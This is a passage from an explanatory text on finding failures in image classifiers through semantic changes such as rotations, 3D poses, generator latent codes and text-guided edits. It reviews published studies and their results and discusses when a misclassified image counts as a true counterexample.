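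$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \theta_j}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_\theta J = \left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x J.$$

The matrix $\partial R/\partial\theta$ has one row per pixel value and one column per parameter. For a 224 × 224 colour image and three parameters, it converts 150,528 slopes into three.

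The three-pixel classifier from earlier makes a good check. Its seed image is (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) and the slopes of its margin are (2, −3, 1). Give it two parameters, a factor $c$ that multiplies every pixel and an amount $b$ that is added to every pixel. At the seed image, where $c = 1$ and $b = 0$, the column for $c$ is the image itself and the column for $b$ is (1, 1, 1), so

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial c} = 2(0.6) - 3(0.2) + 1(0.5) = 1.1, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial b} = 2 - 3 + 1 = 0.$$

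Darkening the image by multiplication lowers the margin, and adding a constant does nothing, as the direct calculation found.

Jain and colleagues used this rule to convert three pixel-level attacks. The simplest is the iterated sign method, which becomes

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_x J\right),$$

with a separate step size α for each kind of parameter. The second attack is a form of projected gradient descent, which uses the gradient itself instead of its sign and keeps θ within a fixed distance of the start. The third adapts an attack by Carlini and Wagner and minimises the size of the change together with a penalty for leaving the label correct.

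All three need the classifier's weights and a *differentiable renderer*, one that can supply $\partial R/\partial\theta$. Most graphics programs can't, because they involve abrupt steps, such as selecting which object is in front at a given pixel. According to *UNDREAM* (2025), differentiable renderers such as Mitsuba and PyTorch3D lack complex weather and simulation features, while realistic simulators such as CARLA provide no gradients. *UNDREAM* introduces software meant to join the two.

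If derivatives are unavailable, a tester can estimate them by *finite differences*, rendering the scene with one parameter slightly higher, then slightly lower, and comparing the scores. This method uses only the scores, but it requires two renders per parameter at every step.

### Why the slope misleads

Gradient search is the standard pixel-level attack, but it did badly on rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues ran it for 200 steps from a random setting, which lowered the classifier's accuracy to 62.7%. A single random setting with no steps lowered it further, to 60.9%. On ImageNet the two methods did equally well. The steps were large enough to cross the whole range twice, so the result wasn't due to too few steps.

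When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift, they saw many small peaks where an uphill search gets stuck. Raising the loss plays the same role here as lowering the margin did with the bus. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the slope gives no direction. The angles that fooled an ImageNet classifier were often scattered, with correct labels in between. Pixel-level searches also face a curved loss, but in practice they keep finding high values. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the peaks are a more serious obstacle when there are only three parameters. That seems plausible, since a search with 150,528 directions has many more ways to get past a small peak.

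The way programs rotate images adds another problem. A rotated pixel usually lands between the original ones, so the program blends its nearest neighbours using bilinear interpolation. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) showed how to pass gradients through this blending, and Engstrom and colleagues used this technique. But the gradient depends only on the blended pixels, so an edge five pixels away has no effect on it. It can also change sign within a one-pixel shift. In a row with values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, it is +0.6 between the first two pixels and −0.7 between the next two. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) calls these gradients poor and replaces them with estimates from several nearby samples.

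Alcorn and colleagues had a similar experience with 3D objects. They searched for poses that would make the classifier return a chosen wrong label. Random search succeeded in 78% of trials, gradient descent with finite differences in 92%, and gradient descent through a differentiable renderer in 32%. They found the renderer's gradients surprisingly noisy, and they warn that its lower image quality and other differences prevent a direct comparison. Finite differences also used more renders than random search. Each method had 100 iterations, but with nine adjustable numbers, a finite-difference step takes 18 renders and a random try takes one.

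Gradient search also looks weak in the VeriVis study, where exhaustive search found up to 64.8 times as many brightness violations. I would be wrong to read much into that ratio, 

since a gradient search follows one path and an exhaustive search counts every bad setting.

### Gradients against samples on 3D objects

Jain and colleagues ran their three attacks on 3,670 test images of objects rendered from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models. The objects came from twelve classes, including buses, cars and airplanes. The attacks changed each object's pose and the corner points of its surface. For comparison, they also sampled five poses per image, at random or from a Halton sequence, leaving everything else unchanged, and kept the most confident error if there was one. These samples changed the pose by up to 0.75 radians (43°) or 0.3 radians (17°).

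| Accuracy after the search | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner gradient attack | 48.5% | 69.7% |
| Iterated sign method | 52.9% | 46.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 65.7% | 61.2% |
| Random, up to 43° | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Halton, up to 43° | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| Halton, up to 17° | 75.7% | 79.3% |

Wide-range Halton sampling lowered both networks' accuracy the most. Narrowing its range from 43° to 17° raised VGG-16's accuracy by 48 points, more than the difference between any two gradient attacks. Accuracy also varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, VGG-16 still recognised 88% of the airplanes but none of the buses.

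When the gradient attacks can change only the pose, as the samplers do, the best of them reduces VGG-16's accuracy to 54.3%. This is slightly lower than the accuracy under random sampling and much higher than under Halton sampling. The 31-point gap between the two samplers is odd, since both choose five angles. If every image received the same five Halton settings, a few unusually harmful angles could explain much of the gap.

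Jain and colleagues prefer gradients because Halton sampling needed about five times as many trials per effective counterexample. That factor is the number of settings they drew for each image. The gradient attacks ran for five iterations, each requiring a render and a backward pass, so they had no clear advantage in computing time.

Jain and colleagues found that changing the lighting had no effect on accuracy, and they left it out of their results. Pei and colleagues, however, found that 22 to 43 of their 200 brightness settings changed the label of an average image, depending on the classifier. The two manipulations are quite different, since moving a lamp in a 3D scene changes an object's shading, whereas adding 100 to every pixel value can wash out a photograph.

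Combined changes lowered the detection score more than single changes did in a further experiment with SqueezeDet, a network that locates cars in synthetic street scenes. The score was 99.4 out of 100, and changing one kind of parameter at a time never brought it below 98.2. Moving, turning and reshaping the cars at the same time reduced it to 65.9.

To check that the objects were still recognisable, Jain and colleagues recruited 30 people online and showed each of them 15 counterexamples. The participants named the object correctly 98% of the time. They rated the realism of the changes at 6.35 out of 10 on average, comparing each counterexample with the unmodified image beside it. If they could also see the unmodified image while naming the object, their task was easier than the classifier's.

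The researchers then replaced half of the training images with counterexamples and retrained the networks. VGG-16's accuracy on the old Carlini–Wagner counterexamples rose from 48.5% to 95.0%, with almost no loss on ordinary images. In a fairer test, a new Carlini–Wagner attack on the retrained network using a smaller set of 232 images, its accuracy was 87.9%, up from 48.3% before retraining. ResNet-50's results were less predictable. After retraining on images from the iterated sign method, its accuracy fell to 33.1% under a new projected gradient attack, although the original network's accuracy had been 61.2% on the full test set.

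Alcorn and colleagues also retrained a classifier on bad poses of their 30 objects. Its error rate on new poses of those objects dropped from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it was still 89.2%. Jain and colleagues had thousands of training images of many different shapes, which may be why their retraining generalized better.

### Tree search: choosing where to change the image

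*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) treats the search as a two-player game.

1. An older computer-vision algorithm called SIFT finds spots that are lighter or darker than their surroundings. For each one it records a position, a size and a strength. No neural network is involved.
2. The program places a bell curve over each spot, wider for large spots and with more weight for strong ones. Together the curves give every pixel a probability, which is highest where the picture has noticeable detail.
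3. The first player picks a spot. The second picks a pixel there and chooses whether to raise or lower it. In the experiments, each move pushed one pixel to its highest or lowest value, and the second player cooperated with the first.
4. The game ends when the classifier returns the desired wrong label or the total change exceeds a limit. The reward is one divided by the size of the change, so smaller changes earn more.
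5. *Monte Carlo tree search* decides which moves to explore. It plays random games from a new position, and credits the reward to every move that led there. It then favours moves with a high average reward, plus some that it has rarely tried. When the time for a move runs out, it commits to the best one and continues from there.

The search needs only the classifier's labels, not its scores, weights or gradients. With a limit of one minute per image, it changed an average of 14.1 pixel values to fool an MNIST classifier, compared with 8.5 for Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack. On a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights, it changed an average of 4.85 out of 37,632 values and took about a third of a second. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

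For an ImageNet photograph, Wicker and colleagues estimate that the game has roughly $50{,}000^{100}$ states, so the search can explore only a tiny part of the tree. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) added other search algorithms that compute lower bounds on the distance to the nearest error. It also had the first player work against the second to measure how robust individual features are.

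This method lies between pixel-level and semantic search. It uses features that a person might notice to choose where to change the image, but it makes the change by turning a pixel fully on or off. A tester learns that a dot near the lamp fools the network, but no rotation, shadow or other change to the scene would produce that dot.

Tree search can also work directly on θ. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, start with Θ as a single box and measure the margin at its centre and at points a third of the box's width to either side. They cut the box into thirds around these points, which adds branches to a tree, then choose which of the smaller boxes to cut next, favouring those with a low margin or a large unexplored area. The rotations, shifts and changes of size found this way reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from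 74% to 46%. Grid search also reduced it to 46%, and random sampling reduced it to 49%. The box method took about 4.5 seconds per image, but the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given precision grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

### Newer models

Wang and colleagues ran the same search on eighteen ImageNet classifiers, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22 pixels and size changes of up to 10%. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 65.6% for the best model, a large vision transformer called BEiT, and from 75.6% to 23.4% for another transformer, ViT-B/32. Larger models tended to do better. Pixel-level adversarial training again made little difference. Inception-v3 ended at 30.6% with it and 28.2% without it.

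Training on many more images has not removed the problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, shifted images by one pixel to imitate a slight camera movement. This significantly changed the internal representations that leading models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2 computed for about 40% of test images. Some networks are robust by design to shifts in which pixels leaving one side reappear on the other, but realistic one-pixel shifts still fooled them 11% of the time. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports a transformer design with better worst-case accuracy under realistic shifts than several standard transformers of similar or larger size.

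*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses search as a defence. Before classifying an image, the system tries rotations, lighting changes and other transformations, and keeps the version that a large pretrained model rates as most typical. This made CLIP, a widely used image-recognition model, more robust without retraining, but it requires a search for every input.

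Vision-language models can fail on rotated images even without a search for the worst angle. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether they recognise rotated characters. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, recognised 4.8% of the rotated letters in Times New Roman and 14.4% of the handwritten ones, averaged over angles from 10 to 90 degrees. Closed models did better but also missed rotated characters.

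## Searching with generative models and text-guided image editing

Rotation formulas and 3D scenes only cover changes that somebody has programmed or modelled. There is no formula for a different haircut, and building a 3D scene for every background in ImageNet is impractical for most testers. A generative model learns such variation from photographs. The generator G replaces the renderer R from the earlier sections, and its list of latent numbers, z, replaces θ. The task is still to find a z that makes the margin negative without changing the correct label.

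Because a generator is a neural network, backpropagation can usually run through the classifier and the generator in one pass to compute the slope of the margin with respect to every latent number. Most graphics programs can't compute these slopes. The tester can also vary things they couldn't change before, such as hair, weather, painting style and background.

The tester loses control over what changes. Raising one latent number may turn the bus a little, brighten the sky and remove a window all at once, and usually nobody knows this in advance. A generator also doesn't guarantee that the changed image still shows a bus, whereas a 3D model of a bus remains a bus when a virtual camera moves around it.

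The tester can get a seed image in two ways. The first is to draw z at random and have the generator produce an image of a particular class, say pizza. The seed is then synthetic, and the tester assumes that it shows a pizza. The second is to start from a real photograph and use an encoder, a network that estimates z from an image. The generator's reconstruction from that z differs from the photograph, sometimes enough to change the classifier's label before the search begins.

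### Sliders for faces

The experiments in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* use numbers to control named features of a face, such as eyeglasses. Most of them use a Fader Network, a generator whose encoder compresses a photograph into a code. To isolate eyeglasses, a second network learns to predict from the code whether the person wears glasses, and the encoder learns to make that prediction fail, until the code holds almost no information about glasses. The decoder rebuilds the face from this code and one extra number. Since only the extra number carries information about the glasses, it controls them, and a tester can adjust it like a slider.

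The classifier under attack labelled celebrity portraits as male or female, with 99.7% accuracy on its test set. For each of 500 test images, the search computed the slope of the loss with respect to each slider, moved the sliders and rendered the face again, stopping when the classifier's label first changed. The comparison method tried ten random settings per image and kept the one on which the classifier did worst.

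| Adjustable attributes | Accuracy after gradient search | Accuracy after worst of 10 random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52% | 89% |
| Age | 35% | 96% |
| Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 89% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| Five attributes (AttGAN) | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Six attributes (AttGAN) | 39.4% | 40.4% |

With Fader Networks, searching with gradients did much better than trying random settings, the opposite of what Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations. A face probably changes smoothly as a slider moves, so there may be fewer of the small peaks that trapped the rotation search. In the last two rows, which use a different generator called AttGAN, random sampling did far better than gradients with five attributes and about equally well with six.

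Changing three sliders together lowered accuracy more than changing any single one. In an artificial task with 100-pixel digits, accuracy also fell as the number of search dimensions increased. The paper also proves a bound on a linear classifier's error rate that depends on the number of attributes, whereas the corresponding bound for pixel-level attacks depends on the number of pixels.

It is less clear whether all these edits preserved the correct label. Adding glasses doesn't change a person's gender, but the shape of a nose may affect whether a stranger would call a face male or female, and so may a moustache, which both AttGAN sets include. The edits also made very large pixel changes, up to 1.74 in the max norm. A pixel-level Carlini–Wagner attack with the same limit reduced accuracy to zero, which isn't surprising, because changes that large could repaint most of the face.

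### A genetic search through latent space

A Fader Network needs training photographs with attribute labels, which most collections lack. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, search the unnamed latent numbers directly. They use a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a population of candidates, discards the worst and recombines the rest. It needs the classifier's scores but no gradients, so the same procedure works with any generator. The quantity to minimise, called the fitness, is a margin:

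$$\mathrm{fitness}(x) = \sigma_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} \sigma_k(x).$$

Here σ is the softmax function, which turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. This margin therefore lies between −1 and 1, and it has the same sign as the margin on the raw scores.

1. Start with a latent vector z whose picture the classifier labels correctly. Create a population of variants $z + \delta\epsilon$, where ε is random noise from a normal distribution and δ is the step size.
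2. Render every vector and compute its margin. If a margin is negative, return that picture and stop.
3. If the best margin is the same as in the previous iteration, double δ. Otherwise set δ back to its initial value.
4. Keep the best vectors and fill the empty places with offspring. To make one, cut two of the survivors at the same random position, join the first part of one to the second part of the other, and add noise with the current δ.
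5. Clamp each number in the offspring to the range that occurred during the generator's training, then return to step 2.

The best vectors stay in the population, so an unchanged best margin means that no offspring beat it.

Here are two iterations with invented numbers. The latent vector has three entries, each between −2 and 2. The population has four members, two survive each iteration, and δ starts at 0.1. The seed vector is (1.8, −0.5, 0.3), with a margin of 0.30.

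| Iteration | Vector | Latent numbers | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1.9, −0.4, 0.2) | 0.22 | Kept |
| 1 | B | (1.7, −0.5, 0.4) | 0.35 | Dropped |
| 1 | C | (1.8, −0.7, 0.3) | 0.26 | Kept |
| 1 | D | (1.6, −0.4, 0.3) | 0.41 | Dropped |
| 2 | A | (1.9, −0.4, 0.2) | 0.22 | Kept |
| 2 | C | (1.8, −0.7, 0.3) | 0.26 | Dropped |
| 2 | E | (1.8, −0.6, 0.4) | 0.24 | Kept |
| 2 | F | (1.7, −0.7, 0.2) | 0.31 | Dropped |
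| Next check | G | (2.0, −0.8, 0.4) | −0.03 | Returned |
| Next check | H | (1.7, −0.4, 0.4) | 0.33 | |

In the first iteration, A improves on the seed, so δ stays at 0.1. E combines A's first number with C's last two, giving (1.9, −0.7, 0.3), and noise then changes it to (1.8, −0.6, 0.4). F is formed the same way from C's first two numbers and A's last.

Neither E nor F beats A in the second iteration, so the best margin stays at 0.22 and δ doubles to 0.2. G combines A's first number with E's other two, and adding the larger noise gives (2.1, −0.8, 0.4). Clamping lowers the 2.1 to 2.0. The classifier mislabels G's picture, and the search returns it.

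Maryam and colleagues used populations of 25, kept the best 10 and allowed 250 iterations. They compared three kinds of generator: a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is trained to compress and rebuild images; a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network, itself trained to detect fakes, classifies as real; and Stable Diffusion, which turns noise into a picture over many steps. Each generator produced 100 seeds per task. The initial step was either 1/10,000 or 1/1,000 of the latent range.

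| Task | Generator | Correctly classified seeds | Errors found, small step | Errors found, large step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | VAE | 99 | 4 | 99 |
| MNIST digits | GAN | 99 | 8 | 96 |
| MNIST digits | Diffusion | 87 | 44 | 87 |
| ImageNet pizza | VAE | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| ImageNet pizza | GAN | 99 | 87 | 99 |
| ImageNet pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 71 | 73 |

Diffusion took about 1.9 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 0.02 for the GAN. With the large step, it needed fewer iterations on the pizza task, an average of 12.5 compared with 47.9 for the GAN. At 25 pictures per iteration, that still comes to roughly ten minutes per seed, compared with 25 seconds for the GAN.

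With the large step, almost every search succeeded, so the number of errors hardly distinguishes the generators. The doubling rule helps explain the high success rate. Ten stalled iterations in a row multiply δ by 1,024, which makes a step that began at a thousandth of the latent range wider than the range itself. After that, only the clamp limits the search. Because the clamp applies to each entry separately, it allows a vector with every entry at an extreme, although training almost certainly never produced one like it. A changed label matters less than whether the picture still shows the seed's class, and the study's human assessors rejected a large share of the images.

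Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, started their search from random latent vectors instead of a seed image, using 100 numbers for MNIST and 80 for CIFAR-10. The better of their two fitness functions rewards a small gap between the classifier's top two classes plus a low score for the class the generator was told to draw. Among 1.5 million generated digits, 35% counted as attacks, and the best rate for CIFAR-10 was 75%. However, their definition of an attack includes images that the classifier labels correctly but with ambiguous scores. Rewarding ambiguity may also lead the search to digits that people can't read.

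### Changing the generator from the inside

A latent vector enters a generator at the beginning, and each layer then adds detail. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, change what passes between the layers. If $g_i$ is the i-th layer and $o_{i-1}$ its input, the altered generator computes

$$o_i = g_i(o_{i-1}) + p_i,$$

and the search adjusts the added values $p_i$. All of them start at zero, so the first picture is the seed image. Gradient steps then raise the score of a chosen wrong class until the classifier returns it with some confidence. The generator was a BigGAN with 18 layers and 512 × 512 pixel output. Dunn and colleagues changed only its first six layers, because early layers tend to determine objects and layout, while later ones determine edges, materials and colours.

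To test whether such pictures reveal anything about the classifier, they planted faults. They retrained one network on pictures of palaces under clear skies and castles under cloudy ones, so that it used the sky to tell the two apart. The search had no information about the sky, but the sky still often changed in a way that revealed the fault. It became cloudier in 67% of the tests that turned a palace into a "castle" and clearer in 73% of the tests that turned a castle into a "palace".

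Seven other planted faults gave mixed results. Colour saturation, which one network used to tell alps from volcanoes, showed up in about nine tests out of ten. The direction of a cup's handle showed up in only 15% or 16%. Another network had learned to associate leaves with oranges but not with lemons. The search removed leaves from oranges in 69% of tests but added them to lemons in only 11%, most likely because this BigGAN rarely draws lemons with leaves. The search can therefore miss faults that involve images the generator rarely produces. Dunn and colleagues judged the pictures themselves, so the percentages are partly subjective.

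They then tested an EfficientNet-B4, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers of the time, without planting any flaw in it. Semantic search easily found at least 200 errors for each pair of classes, but no simple cause, such as skies or leaves, explained them.

Dunn and colleagues' most informative experiment tests classifiers trained to resist pixel-level attacks. They created images that two ordinary networks misclassified, one set by changing pixels and the other through the generator, and tested two defended ResNet-50 networks on the same images. One defended network was trained against changes limited in the $\ell_2$ norm, the other against changes limited in the max norm.

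| Network that the images fooled | Defence of the second network | Its accuracy on pixel-level tests | Its accuracy on generator tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | $\ell_2$ | 56% | 27% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Max norm | 53% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | $\ell_2$ | 36% | 25% |
| ResNet-50 | Max norm | 32% | 22% |

The defended networks correctly labelled many of the pixel-level tests but mislabelled about three quarters of the generator tests. Dunn and colleagues conclude that the two methods find different faults, since fixing the faults found by one does little to fix those found by the other. Tests with hue shifts and rotations also supported this conclusion.

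I would expect the true gap to be somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

In earlier experiments by the same group, people judged that about 80% of such images kept the seed's label, so some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. The defended networks may also have classified BigGAN's images poorly before any manipulation.

*Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (2022) goes further and changes the generator's weights. The method finds the latent vector, or pivot, that best reproduces a given photograph. It then holds the pivot fixed and adjusts the weights until the classifier fails, while keeping the output similar to the photograph. This allows more detailed changes than moving the latent vector does, and classifiers that had done well on other robustness tests failed on the resulting images. But θ now consists of millions of weights, far more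 than the 150,528 values of an ordinary ImageNet picture, so the change is no longer kept meaningful by a small number of parameters. Only the similarity requirement and the generator's earlier training keep it meaningful.

### Toward another class, or toward the average

Two methods from 2026 replace the open-ended wandering of a genetic search with fixed directions. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, introduce LATTE, which starts from a real image and picks a second image, the *anchor*, from a different class. An encoder turns both into latent codes. LATTE then moves the seed's code part of the way toward the anchor's:

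$$z' = z_{\text{seed}} + \tfrac{E}{10}\,(z_{\text{anchor}} - z_{\text{seed}}).$$

The default is E = 3, or 30% of the distance. The generator, a VQ-VAE, replaces each part of z′ with the nearest of 512 fixed code vectors before decoding. This should keep the result close to the kind of images the generator was trained on. The method takes one step per anchor and doesn't adapt to the classifier's outputs, so it is a form of sampling in directions likely to lead toward a decision boundary.

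Duan and colleagues started from 100 correctly classified seed images and compared LATTE with two older latent-space searches, SINVAD and Mimicry. SINVAD moves step by step toward a decision boundary, and Mimicry refines each image over many iterations.

| Per 10,000 images, ImageNet ResNet-50 | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |
| Seeds with at least one changed label | 42% | 98% | 100% |
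| Time | 72 s | 198 s | 51 s |

LATTE's images also stayed closest to their seeds, as measured with DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. On ImageNet, their average distance was 0.066, compared with 0.093 for SINVAD and 0.114 for Mimicry.

Duan and colleagues treat a changed label as a sign of instability, but it is weaker evidence than a confirmed error, because nobody checked whether a picture 30% of the way from a cat to a dog still shows a cat. Encoding and decoding could also change some labels on their own. The count for the digit classifier LeNet-5 also varies, from 2,875 changed labels in the main comparison to more than 4,300 in a second experiment with the same setting.

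Another test avoids relying on the seed's label by showing each picture to two classifiers and counting disagreements. If they disagree about a picture that has exactly one correct label, at least one of them must be wrong. LATTE produced 4,991 disagreements per 10,000 pictures of house numbers, about twice as many as the best competitor.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, move toward the average instead. Their generator, StyleGAN2, first converts z into an intermediate code w. *Truncation* pulls this code toward the average code $\bar w$:

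$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w).$$

Setting ψ = 1 changes nothing, and lower values give more typical but less varied pictures. The *first-flip search* starts at 1, lowers ψ in small steps and stops as soon as the label changes. It varies only ψ, so it is a grid search along a line. Lowering ψ usually makes a classifier more confident, so the flips are more interesting.

For comparison, the researchers blended the seed's code with that of a rival class and used a binary search to find the smallest blend that changed the label. They collected 25 label changes per method and setting, and two people decided which pictures still showed the intended class. The table gives the accepted pictures as a share of all seeds tried.

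| Dataset | First-flip | Best blending variant |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 13.5% |

Merabishvili and colleagues call first-flip the most efficient method, but their figures support this only for clothing. Each percentage is based on at most 25 accepted pictures, so smaller differences between settings could easily be due to chance.

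### Mapping a whole region of failures

The searches described so far all find individual failures. An engineer may also want to know how large the failure region is and where it lies. Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, try to map it with only 650 queries to the classifier. They pick a source class and a target class, for instance stingray and great white shark, and look for latent vectors that make the generator produce a stingray that the classifier labels a shark. They rate each vector by taking the classifier's score for the target class and subtracting its highest score for any other class. The result is positive inside the failure region and zero on its edge.

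The ATLAS method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to the scores collected so far. The model predicts a score μ and an uncertainty σ for every untested vector. ATLAS uses part of the query budget to measure the errors in these predictions, then trains a second model on the errors and subtracts its output. On one artificial function with 100 dimensions, using 50 of the 650 queries this way raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, from 0.003 to 0.288.

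The corrected model then ranks places to explore by two formulas:

$$a_{\text{edge}} = c\beta\sigma - |\mu|, \qquad a_{\text{inside}} = \beta\sigma + \beta\sigma P(1-P) + wP.$$

P is the probability that the vector lies inside the failure region, and c, β and w are fixed weights. In an invented example, two candidates have the same uncertainty, σ = 0.5, and predicted scores of 0.2 and 3. With c = 2, β = 1.96 and w = 40, the edge formula gives 1.76 and −1.04, so the candidate with the score near zero ranks first. The inside formula gives about 27 and 41, so the other candidate ranks first. ATLAS samples around the top candidates from both rankings to find where the region ends and collect examples from its interior.

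Gibson and colleagues tested five classifiers with 20 class pairs each. The next table shows the results for an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained against pixel-level attacks. NES estimates gradients from scores, and SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradients. Spread is the average distance between failures, and spacing is low when the failures form tight clusters.

| Method | Class pairs with a failure | Failures per pair | Spread | Spacing |
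|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 100% | 115 | 3.82 | 0.55 |
| NES | 85% | 145 | 2.43 | 0.61 |
| SignHunter | 85% | 195 | 3.37 | 0.26 |
| Random sampling | 55% | 15 | 4.48 | 0.93 |

SignHunter found the most failures, but many were near-duplicates. ATLAS found fewer failures, and they were more varied. BayesOpt, an older method, is the better choice for a tester who needs only one counterexample, since it found its first failure after 102 queries on average, compared with 162 for ATLAS.

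Pixel-level defences again gave little protection. On CIFAR-10, ATLAS found 203 failures per class pair for a defended network and 72 for an ordinary one. The two networks have different architectures, so this doesn't show that the defence increased the number of failures. All these tests use the class requested from the generator as the correct label.

Looking at many failures together can suggest a cause. Gibson and colleagues noticed open ocean in every picture of a stingray that an ImageNet classifier mislabelled as a great white shark, and they suspect that the network relies on the water. They may be right, but most pictures of stingrays contain water. The evidence would be stronger if the stingray pictures that the network labelled correctly showed less of it.

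### Edits proposed in words

In text-guided search, a person or a language model first describes a change in words, an image editor applies it, and the classifier labels the result. Any counterexample found this way therefore comes with a description of the change. For a photograph captioned "a yellow school bus on a city street", a language model might propose a snowy street, dusk, or a field in place of the street. If the margins for these edits are 1.6, 0.9 and −0.2 (invented numbers), the field is the candidate counterexample because its margin is negative.

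*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) falls between this approach and latent search. The user lists attributes in words, and CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, helps translate each one into a direction in a GAN's latent space. A gradient search then adjusts the strength of all the attributes together until the classifier's prediction changes. Repeating this for many generated pictures shows which attributes affect the classifier most, without a labelled test set. Each direction has a name from the start, but the user has to think of the attributes.

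*LANCE* (2023) uses a language model for this. One model writes a caption for a test photograph, and a specially trained language model changes one aspect of the caption, such as the subject, an object, an adjective or the background. A diffusion model then edits the photograph to match, changing the rest as little as possible. The pretrained classifiers in the study did consistently worse on the edited images, and grouping similar edits showed which kinds of change worsened performance on a given class.

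The language model in *LANCE* doesn't receive the classifier's outputs, so it samples plausible edits but can't direct them towards a weakness. Later systems address this limitation or narrow the task. A self-reflective agent from 2025 forms a hypothesis about what a vision model relies on, tests it with new images and revises it. *RBT4DNN* (2025) tests written requirements, using each requirement's condition to prompt an image generator and its required output to check the model's response. In the 2026 work on driving and rover models discussed earlier, Mozumder and colleagues edit existing images one named feature at a time.

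A text-guided search varies phrases instead of numbers, so it has no direct equivalent of a gradient step or a smallest change. It can test every phrase on a list, but no list can cover every possible description of a street. Image editors also make unrequested changes, so a useful control is to run the photograph through the editor with its original caption. If the classifier also fails on that image, its failure on a version with added snow can't be attributed to the snow.

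## When a misclassified image is a true counterexample

A semantic search stops when the classifier's label changes. If the search has changed a handwritten 5 into a 6, the new label is correct and the image is not a counterexample. The classifier's scores can't distinguish this case from a real error, so a person or some other method has to judge what the altered image shows.

### Valid, label-preserving and realistic

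Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image *valid* if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A photograph of a car is invalid for a classifier of animals, although the classifier will still output an animal label. *Label preservation* also requires the person's label to match the seed image's label. *Realism* is a separate property, which an image has if it could pass for a real photograph or real handwriting. A digitally altered dog can look absurd, and so be unrealistic, but still be valid because a person can recognise it as an animal.

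| Changed image | Valid | Keeps the seed's label | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handwritten 5 bent into a 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A red traffic light shifted in hue to green | Yes | Depends on the classes | Almost |
| A road sign in fog too dense for anyone to read | No | Not as far as anyone can see | Yes |
| A dog with blue fur | Yes | Yes | No |

If the classifier got all four wrong, only the blue dog would be a clear counterexample, and it is the least realistic picture in the table.

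Whether a hue-shifted traffic light is a true counterexample depends on the task. ImageNet has a single class for traffic lights, so the shift doesn't change the label, and a classifier that predicts "mailbox" is wrong. For a classifier that separates red lights from green ones, the same shift changes the label. Even then, two careful people might disagree about the label, because the lit lamp is still the top one, where drivers expect red.

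The sign in the fog is a harder case. A simulator that placed a stop sign in the scene will keep the label even when the fog hides the sign so completely that a person or a network could only guess. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) added synthetic snow to photographs of power lines, and they count a white-out as invalid if even experts can't see whether the equipment is damaged. That makes sense when the requirement is to find damage. But a camera in a Canadian winter will sometimes produce such a picture, and a white-out is a good test if an engineer also requires the system to report when it can't see.

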